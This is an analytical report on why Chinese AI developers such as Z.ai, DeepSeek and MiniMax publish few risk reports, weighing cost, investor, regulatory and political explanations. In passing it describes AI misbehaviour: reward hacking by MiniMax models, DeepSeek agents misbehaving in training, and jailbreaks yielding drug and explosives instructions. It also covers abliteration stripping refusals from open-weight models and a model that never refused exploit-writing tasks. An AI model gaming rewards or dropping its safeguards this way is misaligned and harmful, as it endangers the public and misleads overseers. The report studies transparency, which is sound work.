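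Lack of money is a less convincing excuse, at least for the big groups. The Chinese broker Zheshang Securities estimated ByteDance's capital spending on AI at 80 billion yuan in 2024, according to Anue's *加速AI布局！傳字節跳動延攬谷歌高級副總吳永輝加盟* (2025). Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent together spent about 100 billion. The broker expected ByteDance to spend 150 to 160 billion yuan in 2025, including 90 billion on AI chips. Hiring ten safety researchers and running a fairly large set of tests would add very little to budgets of that size.

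A lack of money was a more plausible explanation for the start-ups until 2026, when some of them raised large sums. DeepSeek reportedly raised 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in June. Z.ai listed its shares in January and later raised about $4 billion in a placement.

Organisations with far smaller budgets than developers such as Alibaba test models for severe risks. Staff of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, contributed to a study that evaluated more than 20 models across seven areas of risk, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. Concordia also runs a platform that monitors frontier risks and has tested whether DeepSeek's models refuse dangerous biological requests. Such tests are shallower than a months-long trial with human novices, but Alibaba could produce them too, given that Concordia can help do so with less money.

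### Z.ai's interpretability plan

Z.ai has promised more money for safety research than any other Chinese developer. In an internal letter in July 2026, its co-founder Tang Jie told staff that the company would prioritize basic research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses human intellect, over quick commercial returns. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists his four priorities as long tasks, autonomous agents, models that train themselves, and "extreme safety governance". For the last, Tang planned to spend on the order of ten billion on interpretability.

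Tang did not name the currency. Inferential Gap presumes he meant yuan, which would make the figure about $1.5 billion, or more than a third of what Z.ai raised in the placement. That would be a huge sum for a loss-making company to spend on one branch of safety research. Tang was also writing after a volatile week for Z.ai's shares, when he had to justify heavy research spending to investors as well as staff. If Z.ai starts recruiting interpretability researchers in large numbers, that will be good evidence that he meant the figure seriously.

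Z.ai may spend all of the money and still not produce the missing reports. Interpretability could one day help a developer detect a model that hides its abilities or deceives its testers, but it does not measure whether the model can guide someone through making a nerve agent. Sceptics also say the field has produced few practical results so far.

### Whether Chinese developers believe in the danger

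Inferential Gap reports much scepticism about extreme risks among the researchers its author has spoken to at Chinese companies and universities. Many thought catastrophe was far-fetched. Some argued that models were not yet capable enough to cause one and that the government would step in if that changed, and a few cited the zero-Covid campaign as proof that the state could handle a crisis. The author admits that the sample is small and suspects that many answers were reflexes from people who work exhausting hours and have had little time to think about the question.

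Staff at Chinese laboratories also told the author that whoever deploys an open model is responsible for its misuse, not the company that released it. People who hold that view have little reason to write a risk report. But the companies that deploy the model need to know what it can do, so the view makes more sense if the developer writes one.

Lambert heard something similar when he visited Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba's Qwen team and others in 2026. When he asked about the economic effects or long-term social risks of AI, far fewer researchers than in the United States had developed opinions or wanted to influence the outcome. They saw their job as building the best model. Lambert at first attributed this to humility, but on 7 May he corrected his article to say that the researchers had grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should be organised.

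The correction weakens his account as evidence of what the researchers believe. People who have learned not to discuss such questions may worry about them and still say little to a foreign visitor. One reader, who claimed to work at a laboratory named in the article, commented that building superintelligence requires thought about society, politics and morality, but that such thinking was often crowded out by an engineering mindset "and also by power". The comment is anonymous and the reader's employment is unverified, but it suggests that the staff do not all think alike.

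Ignorance of the arguments can't explain much either. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, published by AI Frontiers, examined more than 60 mainland Chinese media items about four Western essays on advanced AI and found that the coverage generally summarised the essays' warnings credibly and with urgency. In a 2024 survey, *How do elite Chinese students feel about the risks of AI?*, students at the elite universities from which Chinese AI companies recruit ranked existential risk third among their concerns, behind surveillance and misinformation but ahead of wealth inequality.

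Some of China's most senior AI scientists have warned about the danger for years. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes three of them:

- Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, co-wrote a paper on the risks of AGI in 2021 and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models.
- Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should advance at the same rate as capability.
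- Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary.

Most of the statements Logogram cites were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences, so they were probably not meant to impress foreigners. But none of the three men runs a company that sells a leading chatbot, and their institutions have acted on the warnings to very different degrees. The Shanghai AI Laboratory does much of China's best research on dangerous capabilities, while the Beijing Academy has produced little safety research, even though Huang has called for investment in handling risks to match the enthusiasm for development.

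Z.ai is the main example of a company whose leaders have voiced concern. In 2024 its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed an international statement on red lines for AI, and Tang signed another calling AI safety a global public good. In his July letter Tang wrote that work on superintelligence and on keeping it aligned must advance together. According to The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*, he also holds that safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. This is a serious argument for releasing weights and an even better one for releasing test results, since outsiders cannot oversee a model whose dangers they have to discover for themselves.

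Company pledges are weaker evidence of belief. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites the December 2024 pledge as an example of Western observers imagining that Chinese and Western views on safety are converging. A manager can sincerely promise more work on *anquan* while thinking mainly of content and data protection.

Some of the old reasons for indifference to catastrophic risk are fading. A guest on The Cognitive Revolution's *Inside China's AI Ecosystem* had earlier suggested that China had little alignment research because it had no long history of AGI labs. But in June 2026 DeepSeek said it wanted to be a "driving force" in developing AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026). A company that tells recruits it is building machines more capable than people will find it hard to argue that the risks are too distant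 to study.

### The argument from being behind

A developer can take catastrophic risk seriously and still think that its own model adds little to it. Lambert calls the Chinese laboratories "fast-followers" and puts them three to nine months behind the American frontier. Suppose an American company releases a model, tests it for biological risk and finds that it gives novices little help. A Chinese developer that matches the model six months later can reasonably expect a similar result, and anyone seeking harmful help has already had half a year to try the American model. The Chinese developer would be using scarce chips to confirm a result it already expects if it repeated the tests.

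This is a good argument as long as the American results are reassuring. Once an American developer finds a serious danger, a follower should expect its own models to reach the same level within months, and the argument becomes a reason to start testing. American companies may also delay or restrict such a model, as Tang noted in his letter. If a Chinese developer then releases the weights of a similar model, it may be the first to make the capability available to everyone.

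Open weights also weaken the argument because users can remove a downloaded model's refusals, even without retraining it. A technique called abliteration does this with little computing power by suppressing the internal patterns associated with refusing. An American report on a product with safeguards is therefore weak evidence of what people could do with an open-weight model of equal ability.

Overall rank can also mislead, because a model that trails in general may still lead in one dangerous skill. Z.ai could not have learned from an American system card, for example, that GLM-5.3 would rank first on a benchmark for finding and confirming software vulnerabilities while remaining well behind Anthropic's Mythos at exploiting them.

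The argument can still influence companies. Managers who believe that the Americans have already done the testing will not pay to repeat it, whether or not they are right. The argument may explain the missing biological tests better than a general disbelief in catastrophe does, because it appeals even to people who accept the warnings.

### The cost of writing up a test

Low investment in safety can explain why a company has no dangerous-capability results, but not why it doesn't publish the refusal rates it already has from its filing. Developers usually write a technical report or long blog post about a flagship model, so adding a figure would take little extra work. DeepSeek had enough staff and data to include safety tests in its *Nature* paper on R1, so it must have had the means to include similar results in its reports on later models.

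Staff and money do not appear to be the main obstacle, because ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have plenty of both and publish about as little as the start-ups. A lack of staff may still hold back smaller companies, since dangerous-capability results take more work to publish. The company has to explain its method well enough for outsiders to judge the result, leave out details that would help an attacker, and answer questions afterwards. At a start-up with one or two people on safety, that might take up the weeks before a launch.

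For these three companies, "too little investment" must mean that their leaders did not think the work was worth paying for. They might doubt the danger or be confident that the Americans have already checked for it. Neither view would give them a reason to withhold results they already have. A company that leaves even its refusal rates out of a long technical report must expect that publishing them would bring it no benefit or do it some harm.

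## Commercial and political reasons to keep quiet about risk

Companies that leave out results they already have may be keeping quiet on purpose. Sarah Sun, executive director of the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, thinks Chinese companies have good reasons to do so (Chang and Hsiao, *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*). She argues that OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish risk assessments, partly because these help them raise money. Chinese companies, in her view, avoid publicity about risk because they would struggle to win over China's regulators and investors with a model seen as dangerous.

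A warning about a model's risks can attract investors. A model that finds serious flaws in software can also do valuable work, so a report on its hacking ability is also evidence of its power. In the rest of the report, the company can show investors that it has noticed the danger and has a plan for it. The warning will attract investors only if they expect the company to be free to sell the model afterwards.

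American companies can't fully count on that freedom either. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration was debating how to release two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over safety and national security concerns. Anthropic still publishes long reports, so if Sun is right, Chinese companies must expect either a harsher official reaction or a smaller reward from investors than Anthropic does.

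### Regulators and state customers

Chinese technology companies have seen how abruptly officials can intervene. During the crackdown of 2020 and 2021, the authorities halted the expansion of the ride-hailing company Didi over data security. Inferential Gap suggests that AI entrepreneurs may expect similar treatment if they endanger national security or seriously offend mainstream values.

Some researchers believe the government would step in once models became dangerous enough. If managers share this belief, they have a reason to say nothing. Announcing that their own model had reached that point would invite intervention, and they can't know whether officials would demand a few extra safeguards or stop the launch.

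Z.ai took that risk by warning about GLM-5.3 and still released the model, though it later took down its list of vulnerabilities, perhaps under official pressure. The case shows that a Chinese company can publicly call its model dangerous and stay in business. But a single warning about cyber risk isn't enough to tell how officials would react to, for example, a report that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

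State customers might also react badly to a developer's warnings about its own models. According to figures Z.ai gave investors, institutions accounted for 4.7 billion yuan of China's 5.3 billion yuan market for large language models in 2024. Z.ai had more than 8,000 institutional customers by mid-2025, including public bodies, and it sells cities a system for monitoring bus traffic. An official who bought such a system would be unhappy to read in a newspaper that the supplier considered the underlying model dangerous. If anything went wrong, colleagues would ask why he had ignored the warning.

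Chinese officials might plausibly drop a supplier over a published safety result, but supporters of this argument have not pointed to an agency that did. A large customer can also ask for test results in private. In that case, the fear of losing state contracts would explain why a company doesn't publish its results, but the company would still need to have results to share with the customer.

### What Z.ai and MiniMax told investors

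MiniMax and Z.ai both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and depend on investors to cover heavy losses. MiniMax lost $512 million in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at its listing to about $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). At that valuation, bad news about a flagship model could reduce the company's market value by billions of dollars in a day.

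A company that wants to list in Hong Kong has to tell investors about the main risks to its business. MiniMax warned that flaws in its models, or misuse of them, could lead to lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation. It admitted that it could not control how people used its models and might not find or fix problems in time, or at all. It also warned that the authorities might make it restrict or withdraw features. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. had sued it for copyright infringement over its video generator, Hailuo AI, and MiniMax calculated that it could owe $75 million in the worst case.

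Z.ai's warnings covered competition, its reliance on other companies' computing power and changes in Chinese AI regulation, among other things. It also presented safety as a strength, telling investors that its GLM-4.5 model had the lowest hallucination rate in China. Inferential Gap points out that the company highlighted that it was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the May 2024 Seoul summit, where companies promised to publish safety frameworks. An independent tracker found no evidence that Z.ai had acted on any of the five main areas of those commitments by the February 2025 deadline.

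The companies' posts about their models contain much less on risk. Inferential Gap found no safety results in the posts on MiniMax's M2.7 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1, among others. MiniMax has admitted to some reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Z.ai published coding scores for GLM-5.2 but no results on cyber capability or on how well the model's safeguards worked.

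Both companies can describe AI risks when a stock exchange requires it and shareholders could sue over omissions. This is good evidence that they respond to rules, but weaker evidence that they are hiding test results, because a lawyer can warn that people may misuse a model even if no one has tested it.

A general warning also does a company little harm. Investors expect every AI developer to say that its models may have flaws, so they won't value MiniMax any lower for saying it. But a statement that a particular MiniMax model had helped novices grow a virus would single the company out. A manager could therefore approve a long chapter on risk for the stock exchange and still refuse to publish one bad test score.

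The timing of Z.ai's warning about GLM-5.3 is a partial test of the theory about investors. The company launched its $4 billion share sale in early July 2026, at 1,588 to 1,698 Hong Kong dollars a share, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026). That was roughly 14 times the January price. The warning came about five weeks later, so a cynic could conclude that Z.ai waited until it had the money.

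But Z.ai still had investors and officials to please. Wu and Singh (2026) reported for Reuters that it had also announced a plan to sell shares in Shanghai, which required it to register with the China Securities Regulatory Commission. Inferential Gap suggests that growing evidence of dangerous abilities had probably made Z.ai more worried about legal and reputational trouble. If so, a stock market listing can also push a company towards openness, since shareholders are likely to be angrier about a danger it concealed than about one it announced.

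### Bans, export controls and foreign customers

Some of these companies depend heavily on foreign markets. MiniMax earned $79 million in 2025, more than 70% of it from international markets, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). MiniMax could lose much of its income if a large country banned its products, and admitting that one of its models was dangerous would help anyone arguing for a ban.

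Analysts in Washington are already collecting evidence for that argument. In *Red Lines*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) examined models from seven Chinese developers and called them a serious and growing threat to US national security. He cited a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on American models.

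Remler wants officials to judge a Chinese model by what it can do, whether or not an American model can do more. A Chinese company then couldn't defend itself by pointing out that its model is less capable than the American ones. If its system card admitted that the model can carry out a cyber attack unaided, that would be enough for officials to consider the model a threat.

Remler also wants the US Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. With so little time, the department would naturally start with whatever the developer had published. Most of his six recommendations concern testing and sharing information, and none is a ban. But he intends the findings to inform policy, and a Chinese executive could easily conclude that the US government will keep a record of anything the company admits.

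The assessment of GLM-5.2 by CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, illustrates the kind of finding critics could quote. The model refused most of the openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than the other Chinese ones.

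Z.ai had published none of this. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and dated its assessment 8 July, about three weeks after the release. Staying quiet about the dangers of an open-weight model therefore does little to hide them from a well-equipped government. It mostly hides them from people who can't run such tests themselves, including small businesses that use the model. Silence is more effective for a closed model, because outsiders can test it only through the developer's own service or a partner's.

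Z.ai's place on the US Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organisations on it, is also weaker evidence for the argument than it first appears. Washington added Z.ai in 2025, more than a year before the warning about GLM-5.3, so the listing was not a punishment for the company's candour, and the company's earlier silence had not protected it. The listing may discourage openness in another way. Inferential Gap notes that Western organisations are now warier of working with Z.ai on safety because they fear legal trouble and bad publicity. The company has lost some contact with the people who have most experience of writing risk reports.

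Penalties have also been rarer than the argument might suggest. Remler complained in June 2026 that the United States had imposed no sanctions of any kind on a Chinese AI developer since 2024, though he apparently does not count Z.ai's listing as a sanction.

Keeping quiet also creates political problems for developers. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 without mentioning any pre-launch safety tests. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim wrote that the company might have run tests and kept the results to itself, but he argued that the lack of openness strengthened the case for controls on chip exports. He thought it also helped American companies that wanted to cut corners, because they could say that dangerous models would exist anyway. Axios found that much of the American debate over GLM-5.2 was about the risk of a future surprise. Alex Stamos, a former head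 of security at Facebook, told the outlet that Chinese developers might well have much better models that they hadn't released. A company that publishes little can't easily dispel that suspicion.

A Chinese company might still prefer suspicion to admitting a specific problem, because suspicion falls on all Chinese developers together, while a company that publishes a bad result takes most of the blame itself. If every developer reasons this way, none of them will publish, even though they might be better off if they all did.

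### Official secrecy about emergencies

Colville sees a political reason for silence beyond any one company's interests. Under Xi Jinping, he writes, the Chinese public has learned less and less about emergencies and other incidents. He expects laboratory heads, and the Chinese leaders above them, to decide whether future technical papers mention security problems that arise in training. Executives who have watched officials hide bad news would not need an explicit order to do the same.

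Public optimism about AI may make an alarming report look even more out of place. Inferential Gap cites a survey in which 83% of people in China agreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 42% in the United States. It attributes the optimism partly to the media, where stories of technological accidents are less likely to spread if they could shake confidence in social stability. A Chinese AI company therefore has few worried customers to reassure, and a frank report could make more customers worry.

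Secrecy about emergencies differs somewhat from secrecy about test results, though, because a mining accident or a data leak has already happened and someone may be to blame. A dangerous-capability test assesses harm that a model might do, and a company can present it as proof of foresight.

The subject isn't taboo either. On 30 September 2026 Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, wrote in *Study Times*, a newspaper for Communist Party officials, that AI could cause a disaster comparable to Chernobyl. According to Colville, he wanted no one to develop or deploy superintelligence until people could be sure of controlling it. He pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's trouble with their agents, and he criticised people who cover up problems.

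Zeng's examples were American, and officials also write about AI risks in general terms. Test results for named Chinese products are much harder to find. This pattern fits Colville's argument better than it fits a general ban on the subject. Another possible, simpler explanation is that Zeng wrote about OpenAI and Anthropic because they had published accounts of their problems.

### Telling deliberate silence from indifference

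Sun and Colville infer motives from outside the companies. Nobody making their argument has cited an internal instruction to stay silent, so it depends on what a sensible manager might fear. The lack of a leak proves little, because many Chinese laboratories have no whistleblower policy, as Colville notes, and an employee who leaked such an instruction would have little protection.

Some managers have published results that this fear should have led them to hide. DeepSeek reported in its technical papers that jailbreaks succeeded up to three times as often against its model as against comparable ones from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. It claimed that a separate risk control system solved the problem. It also described agents misbehaving in training.

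The jailbreak figures brought bad publicity. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* used them, along with its own successful jailbreaks of DeepSeek and Alibaba chatbots, to question whether China deserved a leading role in governing AI. A cautious executive would predict this kind of foreign reaction. But the publicity did no obvious harm to DeepSeek's business, judging by the money the company reportedly raised in June 2026.

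Commercial and political motives make it harder to explain why a developer would leave out good news. CAISI found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. The model also resisted attacks that CAISI's software developed specifically for it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the American closed models. Remler had just cited DeepSeek's poor record on the same kind of attack as a reason to distrust Chinese AI. Z.ai could have answered him with a strong result but didn't. It may never have run the test, or may have assumed that nobody would care.

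A defender of Sun's argument could reply that publishing one good score leads readers to ask for others. A company that boasts about its hijacking score must expect questions about biology, where GLM-5.2 did worse than its American rivals, so it may be safer to say nothing about risk. This is plausible, but it makes the argument very hard to refute, because a missing result would support it whether the result was good or bad.

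Unpublished documents would be better evidence. If a company had shown safety results to a large customer or a cloud provider under a confidentiality agreement, it would have chosen to keep them from everyone else, whereas an indifferent company would have had no results to show. Drafts would also help, especially if an early version of a technical report contained a safety section that managers cut before release.

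Researchers can check part of the argument by comparing Z.ai's share price after 14 August with the share prices of other Chinese AI companies. A sharp relative fall would suggest that investors punish companies for warnings. The result would be hard to interpret because Z.ai announced a stronger model at the same time, but repeated falls after other companies' warnings would be good evidence.

DeepSeek reportedly evaluated the severe risks its models pose and decided not to publish the results, although this account relies on unnamed sources. If true, it would be the most direct kind of proof that a company chose to keep quiet about risk.

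## Weak outside pressure to publish

A company that would rather keep its test results private may still publish them if someone it depends on insists. Many people want risk reports from American developers, including safety researchers, journalists, the developers' own staff, business customers and legislators. Perhaps Chinese developers publish less because fewer people ask them to, and because those who do ask can't deprive them of revenue, staff or permission to operate.

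Weak outside pressure would explain much of why Chinese developers publish so little about risks, even if none of them is deliberately concealing anything. Alibaba has the money to write a risk report and already has refusal rates from its filing, but its managers have little reason to write one if no customer, official or employee will notice that it is missing.

### Who can insist

In late 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was researching how to develop and deploy AI capable of improving itself. Former employees publicly attacked the post, and one of them, Miles Brundage, complained that AI companies had not explained why the higher risks were justified. Transformer reported that OpenAI then added a footnote saying that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them. This concession was small, but the critics had no formal power over the company. They probably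 had influence because OpenAI's current researchers know them and could leave for a rival.

Independent testers have a more regular role. METR, an American non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, has evaluated models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. It also belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, formed in late 2025, which has proposed a minimum standard for the independence, access and transparency of such tests. Business customers can switch to another developer, and legislators can summon a chief executive. The leaders of a House committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify after the company published a report on a cyber attack carried out with the help of AI. American pressure does not always favour publishing, since in that case the company's openness brought it unwelcome attention.

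China has safety researchers who could do what METR does. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks, along with a technical report on tests of 18 leading models. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the framework covers cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication, among other dangers. Researchers can run such tests on open-weight models without asking the developer. But they can't make the developer publish its own results, and a company that ignores them doesn't lose sales or a licence.

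The China AI Safety and Development Association has government backing but little leverage. It brings together several Chinese institutions and presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' government AI safety institutes. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) noted that the association had no dedicated staff or budget and was set up mainly to speak for China abroad.

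Some Chinese executives have endorsed the researchers' demands. In July 2025, Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed the Shanghai Consensus, a statement by Chinese and foreign experts that called on frontier developers to give assurances of safety. Signing it did not oblige StepFun to publish anything.

The other groups exert even less pressure. Chinese media rarely dwell on technological accidents, many laboratories have no whistleblower policy, and large customers can ask for results in private. No Chinese legislator appears to have summoned a developer to explain a missing risk report.

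Officials are the great exception, because they can take a product off the market. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, the CAC and its local offices took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. They also removed over six million pieces of illegal or prohibited information. Merits & Tree, a Chinese law firm, summarised the CAC's account of how companies responded:

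- Alibaba improved its tools for matching digital fingerprints and blocking keywords.
- Z.ai built a model to review text, images and other types of content.
- MiniMax identified and blocked attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software.
- DeepSeek added software to detect anomalies in the data it collects for training.

The CAC has an interest in presenting its campaign as a success, and the summary doesn't measure how well these changes worked. But it suggests that four companies that publish little about risk will act when the regulator tells them to. None of the four steps involved telling the public what a model could do, even though MiniMax's work concerned cyber misuse, which a system card would normally cover.

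Chinese developers are therefore under heavy pressure, but over matters other than public risk reporting. This explanation is close to the regulatory one, since the most powerful outsider, the Chinese government, hasn't asked for public reports. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when someone else asks. If outside pressure matters in its own right, a Chinese developer should publish more for a foreign partner, a journal or an international audience whose approval it wants, even if Chinese rules stay the same.

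### Z.ai and the Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to define levels of risk they would not accept, to explain what they would do if a model came near those levels, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The British and South Korean governments organised the pledge, but neither could punish a company for breaking it.

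Z.ai was the only Chinese frontier developer among the pledge's first signatories. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand because they knew the pledge would be much less useful without them. Singer hoped that more would join at the next summit, in Paris. Later signatories brought the total to 20 by September 2025, but DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud still had not signed that November.

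Inferential Gap cites a tracker that found no evidence by the deadline that Z.ai had acted in any of the five areas. The tracker was based only on what the company made available, so Z.ai may have done more than it showed. But publishing was part of the promise, so work that Z.ai kept private would not have fulfilled it.

The Midas Project (2025), which monitors AI companies' promises, found that most of the sixteen signatories had not fully met the pledge, including the American companies Meta and xAI and the French company Mistral. This weakens the idea that Western companies reliably keep their word when outsiders are watching. Z.ai's record was still among the worst, with no evidence that it had met the pledge in any area.

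The later evidence on Z.ai is contradictory. The Future of Life Institute's table *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (November 2025) lists Z.ai as having published a safety framework and begun to implement it. But Elmgren and colleagues had written a month earlier that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments, and December press coverage of the institute's own index said that Z.ai had no public framework. The institute may have credited a document that others did not consider a proper framework, or relied on what Z.ai told it. The table cites companies' survey answers as evidence for Anthropic and xAI, though not for Z.ai. The more sceptical accounts deserve more weight until someone can point to a published Z.ai framework with thresholds and planned responses.

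Z.ai suffered no visible harm from missing the deadline. At the end of 2025, ten months later, it was still telling investors that it had signed the pledge. The company could present the promise as an achievement because few people buying its shares would check whether it had kept it. Meta and xAI had also fallen short of the pledge.

Z.ai does sometimes answer voluntary requests for information. *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) records that, as of July 2025, Z.ai, OpenAI and xAI had answered the Future of Life Institute's safety survey, while DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had not. Anthropic's absence from the first group suggests that a missing answer should not be treated as a sign of secrecy. Z.ai's response shows that a Chinese company may explain its safety practices to a foreign organisation that has no power over it, at least when it can choose its own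 words.

### The AIIA commitments

Most leading Chinese developers made their promises in a domestic industry pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of December 2024. CAICT drew up the pledge through China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). The 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Z.ai, Tencent and a ByteDance subsidiary.

Singer found the Chinese text similar to the Seoul commitments, sometimes word for word. Both sets of signatories promised to test their models for severe threats and to be open about what the models can and can't do. But the Seoul text focuses on red lines and what a company will do if a model crosses them, while the Chinese text puts more weight on protecting data and infrastructure. Singer suggests that the Chinese government may have considered red lines too restrictive when it wanted to encourage AI and was still dealing with the effects of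 its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

Companies have reason to take the Chinese pledge seriously. CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also guides the alliance. In 2019 and 2020, the alliance's working groups made recommendations that later formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company could therefore reasonably treat the 2024 commitments as an early draft of regulation and want to be seen to comply.

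A company can comply with the safety commitments without publishing any test results. The version that CAICT and other institutions released in July 2025, published by the Chinese security news site Secrss (2025), asks companies to test models before releasing or updating them, with emphasis on fields such as industry, education, health care, finance and law. On transparency, it asks them to disclose their safety practices, describe what a model does and its limits, and tell the public about possible risks through documents such as service agreements. A warning that the model may make mistakes would go some way towards meeting that last requirement.

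The July version added a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk situations, but did not name those situations. Concordia AI pointed out that this version also dropped the earlier references to agents and robots, leaving companies to decide which frontier risks to study.

Five more companies had joined by then: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms company ZTE. None is among the nine developers in the SemiAnalysis review, so this second round did little to extend the pledge to the companies whose silence about risks matters most.

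DeepSeek's absence from the second round is poor evidence that it had turned away from the pledge. Elmgren and colleagues called the absence conspicuous, but a reader replied under their article that the July text was only a plan for future work, so no company could have signed it yet. The reader added that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was meeting the original commitments. CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance supports the reader's first point. It counted 22 signatories of the December 2024 commitments, the original 17 plus the five newcomers, and did not list a separate group for the July text.

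CAICT asked companies to report on their progress. By July 2025, 18 had done so, and a public website summarised 43 of their practices, such as how they organised safety teams, tested models and responded to emergencies. Concordia AI found the summaries relatively generic, with no detailed insight into individual companies. For example, they do not show whether a Qwen model can help with a cyber attack.

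No one appears to check the disclosures. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that the industry could in future use test environments and outside partners to check that disclosures are true and effective. If CAICT carries out this idea, a government-backed body will be examining what Chinese developers disclose. So far, it has asked companies for descriptions of good practice, and they have supplied them.

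### DeepSeek-R1 before and after peer review

DeepSeek's R1 model is a better test of outside pressure, because the company described it twice for different readers. The first paper, which DeepSeek posted online when it released the model in January 2025, focused on how it had trained R1 to reason and contained no safety results comparable to those in a system card. The revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature* on 17 September 2025 and included safety tests in its supplement.

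*Nature* has leverage over its authors that a newspaper lacks, because scientists value publication there and the journal's referees can ask for missing evidence before the editors accept a paper. Peer review is therefore a likely reason for the new material. DeepSeek might also have added the tests on its own initiative, since by then it had had months to run them and had many critics to answer. Either way, it chose to include them in the version that other scientists would examine.

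Reporting a weakness did not ensure that DeepSeek had fixed it. The company claimed in its technical papers that its risk control system had dealt with the high jailbreak rate. But when China Media Project tried DeepSeek's own website, where that system was presumably running, it obtained instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives in about five minutes. OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after they tried one of the same prompts. These informal trials can't establish how often the safeguards fail, but they illustrate a limit of peer review, which can require authors to report a result but can't make a company keep its product safe afterwards.

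The *Nature* version also revealed more about training data. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from the research centre Stanford CRFM, credits the paper with clarifying which DeepSeek models had helped to generate material for training R1. It also quotes DeepSeek's admission in the supplement that some of the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek's model may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek denied deliberately adding such answers in the final phase of the underlying model's training.

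These disclosures were far from complete. The first fifteen indicators in the Stanford assessment concern data, and DeepSeek earned a point on only four of them. It failed one because it did not name the software that collects its web pages. A user had asked DeepSeek for that name on GitHub and received no reply. The question was simple, but the user had no leverage over DeepSeek.

DeepSeek did not make safety results a regular part of its releases. It reported none with V3.2, less than three months after the *Nature* paper. Shakeel Hashim wrote in *Transformer* that V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, and DeepSeek may have thought so too. But the company had just published safety tests on an older model, so it almost certainly knew that people wanted them.

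The contrast between R1 and V3.2 is the best evidence that outside pressure affects what developers publish. DeepSeek had the same Chinese regulator and much the same commercial reasons for silence with both models, but it reported safety tests only for R1, when it had to satisfy a journal. One pair of releases can't prove that the journal made the difference. V3.2 was an update, and DeepSeek may have reserved its fullest account for its most famous model.

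Journal papers are also a poor substitute for reports published at release. The *Nature* paper came out about eight months after the weights, by which time anyone who wanted the model could have downloaded it. Peer review can improve what a company eventually tells other scientists, but it is too slow for people deciding whether to use a newly released model.

### How far foreign law reaches

A law can require a report earlier than a journal can, if it applies to the company. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It covers companies outside Europe, including Chinese ones, if they put their models on the European market. The strictest duties, including risk assessment, apply only to the most capable models.

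Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the code of practice, but no leading Chinese developer was on the European Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. A company that has not signed has made no public promise to follow the code's rules on risk, though it can still obey the Act.

California's law on frontier models applies more narrowly. Its most extensive requirements are for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took an enormous amount of computing power to train. MiniMax, with revenue of $79 million in 2025, is far below the revenue threshold. Alibaba and Tencent are far above it, but they may not have used enough computing power for the law to cover them, because Chinese companies are short of chips.

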